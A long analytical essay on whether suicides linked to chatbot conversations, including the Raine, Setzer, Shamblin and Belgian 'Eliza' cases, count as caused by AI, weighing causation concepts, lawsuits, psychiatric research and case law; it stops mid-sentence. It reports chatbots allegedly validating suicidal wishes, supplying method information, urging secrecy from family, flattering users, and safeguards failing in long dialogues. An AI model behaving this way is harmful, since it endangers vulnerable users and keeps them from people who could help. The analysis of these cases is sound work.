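# Whether deaths linked to chatbot conversations should count as caused by AI

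## The deaths in dispute and what "caused" can mean

Since 2023, families, journalists and lawyers have publicly connected a number of deaths, most of them suicides, with long conversations the person had with an AI chatbot. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. People use them for homework and recipes, and also for company and to talk about their troubles. Some of the bereaved hold the chatbot responsible, the companies deny that it is, and psychiatrists and commentators hold a range of views in between. A *linked death* is a death that someone has publicly connected with a chatbot conversation, whether or not the conversation helped cause it.

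Everyone in the dispute talks about cause, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old American, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's review of such claims. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, makes the weaker claim that his exchanges with ChatGPT contributed to his death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a court that the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). All three claims could be true of the same death if each speaker meant something different by "cause".

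### Seven deaths

The earliest of the central cases is that of a Belgian man in his thirties, whose suicide the press reported in March 2023. He had spent six weeks writing to "Eliza", a character on the chatbot app Chai. His widow, who gave the chat logs to journalists, blames the exchanges. She says he had become extremely anxious about climate change, and that the replies fed a belief that he could give his life in return for AI saving the planet. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working on safety. The public account comes from newspaper reports, with no trial record to support it.

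Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For about ten months, he had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he formed an intense attachment to a character from *Game of Thrones* and withdrew from the people around him. She sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go forward, and in January 2026 the parties settled on undisclosed terms.

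Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and his parents say he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT became their son's suicide coach. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. In its answer, OpenAI says Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. The suit is still pending.

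Seven more suits followed on a single day, 6 November 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two organisations that bring cases against technology companies, filed them in California state courts, as MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) recorded. Four concern suicides in the summer of 2025:

- Amaurie Lacey, 17, who died in June. His father is suing.
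- Zane Shamblin, 23, who died in July. His parents are suing, and their lawyers say they are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI of manslaughter, in Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.
- Joshua Enneking, 26, who died in August. His mother is suing. (The plaintiffs' own court papers give his age as 26 on one page and 32 on another.)
- Joseph Ceccanti, 48, who also died in August. His wife is suing.

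All four families blame GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT their relatives used. They allege that OpenAI released it too early and that it was sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter users and agree with them. Their lawyers date the harm in every case to April 2025 or later. The other three plaintiffs who sued that day, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are alive and attribute their delusions to ChatGPT.

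### Where the lawsuits stand

Coordination in California allows one judge to take charge of related suits from different counties. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for 12 suits against OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank's suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published the day before the order, gave the number of suits as 13, probably because it included one that Murphy left out for lack of evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

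The number of suits has grown since. By late July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Four more private suits arrived in mid-October, including the Habib family's, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported that the lawyers expected those to join the others. On 1 December 2026 The San Francisco Focal put the total at 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. That figure fits the trend, but it comes from one local outlet, not the court. It also counts lawsuits rather than deaths, and several of the plaintiffs are alive.

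As far as published reports show, no judge or jury has decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and no trial date has been announced. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company liable at all. The rulings so far concern other matters. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate federal suit over the Soelberg killing while the state courts handled their cases. That settled which courts would hear the claims. The May 2025 ruling in the Setzer case did not decide causation either. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Garcia's allegations mostly did.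 The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether they were true.

A settlement decides even less. One side drops the claim, the other pays or promises something, and the case closes without anyone weighing the evidence. Suppose a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of losing $40 million and expects a trial to cost $6 million in legal fees. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 40 + 6, or $10 million, so it would be sensible to settle for $9 million even though it is 90% sure it would win. A family may also settle a strong case, since a trial can mean years of delay and hostile questions about a dead child. Even the size of a payment would reveal little about cause, because the risk of losing depends on every contested issue, including whether an app counts as a product and whether free-speech law protects its output. The amount in the Setzer case is not public. In American federal courts,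 Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars anyone from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid.

Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix describe it, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A court could rule for the states on that charge without deciding what caused any particular death.

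### Kinds of cause

An everyday case helps separate the senses of "caused". A man has a few drinks at home on a winter evening, then goes to a bar. Over four hours the bartender serves him nine more, the last four when he is plainly drunk. Twice she tells him to take a taxi, and then she pours him another. He drives away, goes off an icy road at a bend and dies. Did the bar cause his death?

One way to answer is to imagine the evening without the bar's part in it. A *but-for cause* is something without which the death would not have happened when it did. Without the last four drinks, and with everything else the same, he might have got round the bend. The words "when it did" matter because everyone dies eventually. Even if he would have died in another crash a month later, the drinks still shortened his life by a month.

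The test's answer depends on what takes the place of the thing removed. If the bar had been closed that night, he might have gone to the one across the road and died on the same bend. If the bartender had stopped serving him at the fifth drink and called the taxi herself, he might have lived. "Without ChatGPT" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the person never had a chatbot, or that he had a version that ended the conversation when he wrote about suicide. These comparisons can give different answers. For someone with nobody else to talk to, having no chatbot might have been no better, while a safer one might have saved him. The families suing OpenAI complain about ChatGPT's design, so the comparison that matters most in their cases is with a safer version.

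A *contributing cause* is one of several things that together brought the death about or made it more likely. The nine drinks qualify, and so do the ice and the drinking at home. Suppose the man had visited both bars and each had served him enough to make him drive off the road. Neither would be a but-for cause, since the other bar's drinks would have been enough, yet it would be odd to say that neither contributed to his death. California's courts cover such cases by asking whether something was a *substantial factor*, a contribution that is more than remote or trivial. Contributing cause is an easier standard to meet than but-for cause, so it includes a great deal. Even the friend who suggested going out that night contributed in a weak sense. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so "the chatbot contributed" can be true but uninformative unless someone adds how much.

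Neither idea settles who should answer for the death. Lawyers use the term *proximate cause* for a cause close and foreseeable enough for the law to hold someone answerable for the result. Deciding what qualifies is partly a judgement about policy, as alcohol law shows. Under California's Civil Code, the proximate cause of injuries that a drunk person inflicts on others is drinking the alcohol, not serving it, with an exception for sellers who serve an obviously drunk minor. Texas allows claims against a seller who served someone so obviously drunk that he was a clear danger to himself and others. The same crash can therefore leave a seller liable in Texas but not in California. These statutes don't cover software, and courts have yet to decide whether a person's own decision to end his life cuts off a chatbot company's responsibility.

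The remaining distinction is between general and specific causation, which require different evidence. *General causation* is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm. *Specific causation* is whether the exposure caused the harm in a particular person. Alcohol can cause crashes, for example, but a particular drunk driver may have crashed because a deer ran onto the road. Statistics can help establish general causation, but they are not enough to establish specific causation. If drunk drivers crash five times as often as comparable sober ones, then four out of every five of their crashes would not have happened had they been sober, but we can't tell from that figure which four. To determine whether alcohol caused a particular crash, an investigator needs evidence from that crash, such as skid marks, a blood test and signs of a deer on the road.

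The plaintiffs' lawyers claim both general and specific causation in the memorandum they filed to get the California suits coordinated. Their general claim is that "ChatGPT and analogous AI chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The memorandum, which is in the San Francisco Superior Court's file, also makes five specific claims. It describes Adam Raine, Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti in nearly identical words, as people who died as a result of "ChatGPT caused harms" such as delusional disorder and suicidal ideation, though they ranged from a schoolboy of 16 to a married man of 48. The lawyers had a reason to stress the similarities, since coordination depends on what cases have in common, and they told the court that the suits had almost no differences that mattered. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post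 on a law professors' blog, calls the motion "a partisan presentation", as such motions are by nature. One judge can sensibly gather the evidence on what ChatGPT can do to its users, but what it did to Amaurie Lacey has to be established from the facts of his life.

Better evidence would narrow many of these disagreements, but not all of them. Imagine two readers, Anna and Ben, who have studied every message between the Belgian man and Eliza. They agree about the six weeks, his dread of climate change and the replies he received. They also agree, though nobody can know this, that he would have lived through that spring without Eliza. Anna says AI caused his death, because without it he would not have died when he did. Ben says it did not, because the man was already in despair and made his own decision. He thinks a company that offers a chat app to strangers no more caused the death than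 the bar caused the crash. Neither has a fact wrong, and more chat logs would not change their minds, yet their counts of people killed by AI would differ by one.

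## Whether the chatbot contributed to the death

Few people who die by suicide leave a record of their last months of conversation. Several of the people in these cases did, and their families have built an argument on the logs:

1. The chatbot validated the person's wish to die, discouraged him from telling his relatives or gave him practical help.
2. Each of these makes a suicidal person more likely to die.
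3. Therefore the conversations contributed to his death.

Such replies would be dangerous. Suicidal crises often pass, so practical help with suicide during one can be fatal. If a person hides his thoughts from his family, the people most able to get him treatment may not know he needs it. And if a confidant agrees that he has reason to die, he doesn't hear an objection that might have held him back.

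The conclusion is less secure, because "contributed" can mean two things. It follows from the premises that the replies made the death more likely, but not that they helped bring about this particular death. The stronger claim is one of specific causation, and to establish it the families need evidence about the person as well as the replies.

### What the logs show

The Belgian man's widow told *La Libre* that her husband would still be alive without his conversations with Eliza. This but-for claim is stronger than a claim that the chatbot contributed, and the published extracts can't establish it. They are good evidence, though, that Eliza validated his suicidal thinking. It reportedly asked him why, if he wanted to die, he hadn't done it sooner, and told him that the two of them would live together in paradise. He already thought his death might save the planet, and the promise of paradise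 gave him a second reason to want it. The extracts show much less about how close he was to suicide before the six weeks of conversations began, and the public has little beyond his widow's account on that point.

The last messages in the Setzer complaint are harder to interpret. Sewell promised the character that he would come home to her, and she asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what she would say if he could come right away, and she urged him to. His mother takes the exchange as encouragement to die. She also says the chatbot gave him no helplines, according to Fortune (2025). On its face, the exchange is a love scene, and a program playing that role might have produced the same lines for a boy who meant only that he would be home soon. But Sewell had told the character about his suicidal thoughts, and causation depends on how he understood her words.

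Garcia may have stronger evidence from the ten months before, when she says her son grew attached to the character and withdrew from everyone else. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on testing the safety of chatbots, argues that risk builds up over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If so, a harmless final message would not show that the app played no part in the death.

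The Raine case has the fullest public record, with examples of all three kinds of reply. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival, and offering to help him write them a letter. It alleges that ChatGPT also answered technical questions about methods, including on the night he died. After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. Minutes later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to.

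That exchange, two weeks before his death, is probably the best evidence of contribution in any of the cases. Most of the quoted replies could have affected Adam only by changing his mood, and nobody can now measure that effect. In this one, the chatbot argued against a specific act he proposed that might have saved him, and his parents say they never learned of the danger. He might have decided against it anyway, or they might have missed the sign, so the exchange doesn't prove that the reply was a but-for cause of his death.

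The other families rely on different parts of the argument. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told him he was ready shortly before he died, which is strong evidence of validation if their quotations are fair. The suits over Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking depend more on practical help, since both families allege that ChatGPT supplied information about a method. Joseph Ceccanti's wife alleges a longer series of events, in which he had delusions, spent time in hospital, and returned to ChatGPT after he gave up therapy.

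Some of the numbers in the Raine complaint are weaker evidence than they seem. The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. But chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users do, and the count doesn't separate replies that encourage suicide from replies that warn against it or name a suicide hotline.

### OpenAI's alternative causes

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI gives four main reasons to doubt that ChatGPT was responsible. The company says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website. It also says that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, who by his own account ignored him, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI also argues that he misused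 the product, which is a different kind of defence. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, complains that the family's original suit quoted the chats selectively.

The two sides barely disagree about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. The Raines' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT, the day before he died, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But a long-standing vulnerability can't by itself explain why he died in April 2025, at 16, after surviving the previous five years, so something must have changed. His use of ChatGPT had changed, but his grandmother and his dog had also died, a bowel condition had worsened, and he had left the basketball team and moved to online schooling. Any of these changes could have contributed, alone or together. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues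 (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability and a chatbot's tendency to flatter can combine in this way to produce delusions. If something similar happened to Adam, his history would help explain how ChatGPT harmed him.

OpenAI's claim about ignored pleas is harder to assess. Adam's father testified to the US Senate in September 2025, "We had no idea Adam was suicidal or struggling the way he was" (Raine, 2025). An episode in the complaint could reconcile the two accounts. Adam told ChatGPT that he had leaned in close to his mother, hoping she would notice an injury from an attempt, and that she said nothing. He may have taken her silence as a rejection even if she didn't know he was asking for help. ChatGPT replied that it must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me." OpenAI's evidence that people ignored him comes from what he told a chatbot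 that, by his parents' account, was encouraging him to see things that way.

Nobody seems to dispute that ChatGPT often told Adam to get help. A news report stored in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms attributed to AI, describes his father repeatedly finding such messages. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's count is higher, perhaps because it also includes advice to talk to someone he trusted. The Raines say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If OpenAI's and the Raines' figures are both correct, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help about once for every four flagged messages.

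Those directions count in OpenAI's favour if we compare ChatGPT with no chatbot, since Adam might otherwise have had nobody urging him to call a hotline. They hardly matter if we compare it with a safer ChatGPT, which would have given the same directions but would have differed in its other replies, such as the one about keeping his plans hidden. The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, stressed those replies when he told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said".

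OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Its blog post, which the Raines quote, gives the example of a chatbot that first points a user to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its rules. The Raines add that GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's test of requests for self-harm instructions when the requests were single questions, but 73.5% when they were part of longer dialogues. The dialogues may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not account for the whole drop. Still, the results make it plausible that the same system could give a hundred correct replies and several terrible ones.

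### When two causes would each have been enough

OpenAI's point about other sources of information makes ChatGPT like one of the two bars that each served the driver enough to make him crash. If Adam got the same information from ChatGPT and from a website, and either alone would have been enough, neither passes the but-for test, and each company could avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the California Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that used the but-for test. A 12-year-old boy who couldn't swim had drowned in a lake on an outing with a friend's family. The trial judge told the jurors that a proximate cause was one without which the injury would not have occurred. They decided that the defendants had been negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the boy's death. The Supreme Court thought that jurors would find "proximate"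 confusing and might look for the cause nearest in time or place to the death. It said that juries should instead decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.

The substantial-factor question works better for the case of ChatGPT and the website. A jury could find that both were substantial factors, since each gave Adam the information and neither contribution was trivial. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so his earlier suicidal thoughts would not automatically defeat the claim.

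The test still includes the but-for idea, though. California's standard jury instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts make an exception when two independent causes were both at work and each was enough to cause the harm. So it matters whether Adam got the relevant information from the website or only could have. If he only could have, the website was not a cause of his death, the exception would not apply, and the jury would again have to ask what would have happened without ChatGPT.

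This defence also covers only one of the three kinds of reply. A website may have offered the same information as ChatGPT, but the public accounts of OpenAI's answer don't suggest that anyone else told Adam to hide his plans from his family. The test also doesn't apply to the other two central cases, since the Belgian case never went to trial and Garcia sued in Florida.

### What psychiatrists make of it

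The standard view in psychiatry is that suicide has many causes. Mental illness, loss, pain, isolation, alcohol and access to a method can all contribute, often together. The World Health Organization therefore advises journalists not to reduce a suicide to a single factor. This is a good reason to distrust a headline that says a chatbot killed someone, but the chatbot could still have been one of the causes. The standard view also counts against explaining Adam's death entirely by his history.

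Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, thinks the danger is already clear. For their *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he and Luciana Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University, searched academic databases and the press for reports of harm involving about 30 chatbots and mental-health apps ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). They concluded that suicidal patients should not use chatbots, because the programs tend to validate users, which can strengthen self-destructive thoughts and "turn impulses into action". In one test they cite, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself.

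The test is good evidence that chatbots can produce dangerous replies, but it can't show what those replies would do to a real 14-year-old. Frances and Ramos call their evidence "necessarily anecdotal", and they searched for terms such as "chatbot adverse events", which would find reports of harm and miss people whom a chatbot helped. Because one of their examples is the Setzer lawsuit itself, their report can't independently support Garcia's claims, though it explains why a psychiatrist would find them believable.

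Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, has focused on delusions, false beliefs that a person holds despite clear evidence against them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, traces the concern to his 2023 suggestion that realistic conversations with AI could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. Many users and relatives have since written to him with accounts that seemed to fit. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes his plan to test the idea, beginning with case reports from clinics.

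His group also searched about 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The notes came from the records of all 53,974 people who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes separately and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of those cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

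In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg". He could well be right, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. But finding more cases would not show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot, and Østergaard says that a causal link is difficult to prove. He still thinks psychiatrists know enough to warn people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder about chatbots. That is reasonable, because a doctor can advise caution on weaker evidence than a court needs to hold a company liable.

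Others doubt that "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use, is new. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary from October 2025, notes that patients in earlier decades believed that the radio, the television or the internet was sending them personal messages. Perhaps people who would once have had delusions about the radio now have them about ChatGPT. If so, the chatbot has supplied the theme of the illness without causing it. But the commentary does not call chatbots harmless. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer a person who has delusions about it, agree with him and elaborate on what he believes. Chatbots also often fail to balance support with gentle challenge, as a therapist would.

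The most careful reviews leave this question open. *Characterizing the spiral*, from June 2026, proposes a way that flattering and highly personal replies could amplify a delusion, but states that no reported case has established a causal relationship. AI may have contributed by triggering or amplifying the psychosis, or it may merely have become part of an illness already under way, which would not count as a contribution.

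Doctors sometimes judge a chatbot's role in a single patient's illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, they concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration, though not the primary cause of the illness. They could observe a living patient, and they knew about the drug use. Nobody had those advantages with the Belgian man, whose case most resembles the ones in this literature. The research is less useful for the cases of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, whose parents' central complaints concern despair, attachment and secrecy more than delusion.

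### What the evidence can establish

Reverse causation is the hardest problem for all this evidence. People may turn to chatbots because they are in crisis, so heavy use would often precede a suicide even if the conversations had no effect. The Danish study's criteria for potential harm, for example, included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, which a patient might well do because he was already suicidal.

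Adam Raine's heavier use of ChatGPT could also have been either a cause or a result of his despair. His parents allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on suicide in February 2025, and that his use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold. His parents attribute these increases to the rule change. But he might also have written more, and more about suicide, if his condition was getting worse for other reasons. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a wish to die probably wasn't why he started using it, but it may have been why he continued. Both effects could have operated at once, with despair increasing his use and the chatbot's replies deepening his despair.

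Chat logs can help to separate these possibilities because they preserve the order of events. They can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and whether the user changed his plans after a reply, but not how he took the reply or what happened when he put the phone down. Outsiders also can't judge the whole conversation while they depend on extracts that one side chose. OpenAI gave the court Adam's transcripts under seal in November 2025. According to the company, by mid-December the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed.

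Case reports add a doctor's knowledge of the patient. They can establish that a pattern occurs and suggest how it works. But doctors tend to publish the striking cases, and even a careful report can't show what would have happened if the patient had never used a chatbot.

A psychological autopsy, in which investigators reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from medical and school records and interviews with people who knew him, could show more of Adam's life outside the chat logs. Investigators could look for signs that he was in danger before the autumn of 2024, and for what else changed the following spring. The results would still depend on the memories of people who know how he died, and in a lawsuit some of those people would also be plaintiffs. Adam's father remembers him as extremely optimistic about his plans until his final weeks, while Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since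 he was about 11. An investigator would have to work out how accurate each account was before deciding how much difference ChatGPT had made.

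## Whether the user's own act breaks the legal chain

Even if a jury decides that ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, his parents could still lose. They also have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a proximate cause. OpenAI can argue that Adam's suicide, as his own act, was a *superseding cause*, a later event or act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of legal responsibility.

An earlier act is still a cause of the harm even if a court finds a superseding cause. If a driver leaves a van unlocked with the key inside, and a thief takes it and hits a pedestrian, the driver's carelessness is a but-for cause of the injury whether or not a court holds him liable. In *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California Court of Appeal case about a man's suicide, Justice Duniway quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who wrote that the issue "has nothing to do with causation" and arises only once the defendant's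 conduct is clearly a cause in fact. The court then has to decide who should be held responsible for the death.

### The traditional rule and its exceptions

American courts used to treat suicide as a superseding cause in nearly every case. In 1881, the US Supreme Court refused to hold a railway liable for the suicide of a passenger it had injured in a collision. Duniway suspected that the rule came in good part from old English criminal law, which made suicide a felony and punished it by seizing the dead person's goods. Suicide has never been a crime in California, so he felt free to reconsider the rule.

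A better reason for the rule is that it protects blameless people from liability by treating the dead person's own decision as breaking the legal chain. A partner who leaves or an employer who dismisses someone can be a but-for cause of a suicide, and ordinary life would be very hard if all such people risked paying damages. But the rule assumes that the person decided freely, at a time when they may have been least able to.

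Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused Tate to humiliate him in front of friends, relatives and business associates. They sued for both intentional harm and negligence, and Duniway set a different rule for each. Someone who intends to cause serious mental distress is liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if he could not have foreseen the death and the victim could have held back. Someone who is merely negligent is liable only if he causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, whether or not the victim knew what he was doing. If the victim could have decided against suicide, his act is a superseding cause and the negligent person is not liable.

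*Tate* helps the families suing chatbot companies in one way. The alleged wrong in that case consisted largely of words, so a company can't escape liability simply because its product only produced text. The case's rule on intent helps them less. A program is not a legal person, so the intent must be the company's, and knowing that a product is risky falls short of wanting its users to suffer. Megan Garcia sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress over Sewell Setzer's death, but the judge dismissed that claim because she had not alleged sufficiently outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

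Much of the families' best evidence shows a chatbot giving someone reasons to die. But a person who weighs reasons and finds them convincing seems to be making a choice, and under *Tate* that choice protects a careless defendant. Oddly, a company would be safer if its chatbot had talked a man into suicide than if it had driven him out of his mind. Joseph Ceccanti, whose wife says he had delusions, may therefore fit the exception better than Adam Raine, who discussed his plans for months. The Raines could answer that Adam wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, which suggests he doubted that he could stop himself.

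Duniway did not decide whether a careless defendant is liable for a truly voluntary suicide that it could reasonably have foreseen, though he noted that a foreseeable act by a third person usually doesn't excuse the original wrongdoer. This may be the most important question in the opinion for the suits against OpenAI. A later Californian case answered it for one kind of defendant. Jeffrey Green entered a voluntary, non-medical drug rehabilitation centre and wrote a note there saying he would be suicidal if he left. In 2021 an appeal court held that a centre which could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide could not plead superseding cause, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide may not assert* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. But the centre had admitted Green as a patient, and OpenAI can argue that it never took Adam into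 its care.

### Counsellors who are not therapists

A duty of care can matter so much because it may include a duty to guard against suicide. If a hospital carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone, it would make little sense for his suicide to excuse the hospital. *Tate* also cites cases in which courts held bars liable for a customer's suicide under statutes on alcohol sales, even though drink was only a contributing cause.

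The Supreme Court of California case *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned people who had listened to a suicidal man but were not his doctors. Kenneth Nally, 24, had talked to pastors at his church about his depression. After he survived a suicide attempt, he told two of them he was sorry it had failed, and they did not tell the hospital. He died about three weeks after the attempt. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

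The court ruled that the pastors had no duty to prevent Nally's suicide. It had imposed such a duty only where there was a special relationship, like that between a hospital and a patient in its custody, and foreseeing the danger was not enough to create such a relationship. It also thought the link between the pastors' conduct and the death was "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, and his parents had rejected advice to put him in a psychiatric hospital.

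OpenAI could use much of this reasoning, because ChatGPT is not a licensed therapist and doesn't control where its users go or what they do. If knowing that someone is suicidal doesn't create a duty, then the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged don't create one by themselves.

But the court worried that liability would discourage "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", and a chatbot subscription is commercial. Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, and Sewell paid $9.99 a month for Character.AI's premium version. The majority also left room for claims against counsellors who are not therapists but hold themselves out as professionals. Justice Kaufman, who agreed with the result, thought the church had held itself out in this way and owed Nally a duty, though he found no proof that the pastors had breached it or caused the death. This exception fits Garcia's case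 better than the Raines', because one of the characters Sewell talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist.

The biggest difference is that the main claim in *Nally* was about failing to prevent a suicide, while the families suing OpenAI say ChatGPT made a suicide more likely. A passer-by usually has no legal duty to rescue a drowning man, but someone who pushed him in can't rely on that rule. Nally's parents also alleged that the pastors had encouraged his suicide. Much of their evidence was a recording of a class that one pastor taught 18 months after the death, which the trial judge excluded, whereas the Raines have their son's messages with ChatGPT.

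### When words overpower someone's will

*Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, shows that one person's words can be the legal cause of another's suicide. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died at 18. For nearly two weeks she had pressed him by text to kill himself, scolding him for delaying and making him promise to do it. The trial judge found those messages reckless but held that they did not cause Roy's death, because he was acting on his own plans until the last moments.

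Then Roy broke off his attempt. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to go back, and he did. She did not call for help. The judge found that her conduct in those final moments caused his death and convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. The higher court upheld the conviction, reasoning that she had overpowered Roy's will. That reasoning is close to Duniway's question about whether a person could have refrained, though the Massachusetts courts were applying criminal law, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

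The families can cite *Carter* to argue that words from someone who isn't present may be enough to cause a suicide. However, the judge did not treat the weeks of pressure as a cause, and most of the evidence against chatbots is of similar prolonged pressure. Few of the quoted replies resemble Carter's last instruction. The character Sewell was talking to urged him to come home moments before he fatally injured himself, but the words were ambiguous. When Zane Shamblin indicated that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT allegedly sent him a farewell, which Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* quotes from the complaint. A farewell endorses a person's decision but does not overpower their will. ChatGPT did work against Adam's impulse to seek rescue when it asked him not to leave a sign for his family, but that was two weeks before his death.

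Carter's conviction also depended on what she knew about Roy and the risk she chose to take. A court cannot convict a program of recklessness, so a prosecutor would need to show what people at the company knew. Proving what was said would be easier, because a chat log preserves every word. There was no recording of Carter's calls with Roy, and the crucial evidence was a text she sent a friend two months later.

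### Misuse and foreseeability

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributes Adam's death to his own misuse of ChatGPT, including uses that it says it did not authorise, intend or foresee. It also relies on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Both arguments hold Adam responsible, on the view that he acted freely and against the company's rules.

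The terms of use may help OpenAI show that Adam was partly at fault, but they are poor evidence that his conduct was unforeseeable. Similarly, a hotel's "no diving" sign at the shallow end of its pool is evidence that the hotel warned its guests, but also that it knew they might dive.

Misuse is a hard defence to prove in California. Under the standard jury instruction, the company must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. It is hard to see how a teenager confiding in a chatbot could meet that description. The family's amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood". If that is right, OpenAI expected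 people to tell ChatGPT that they were suicidal.

The Raines make three replies to the misuse defence:

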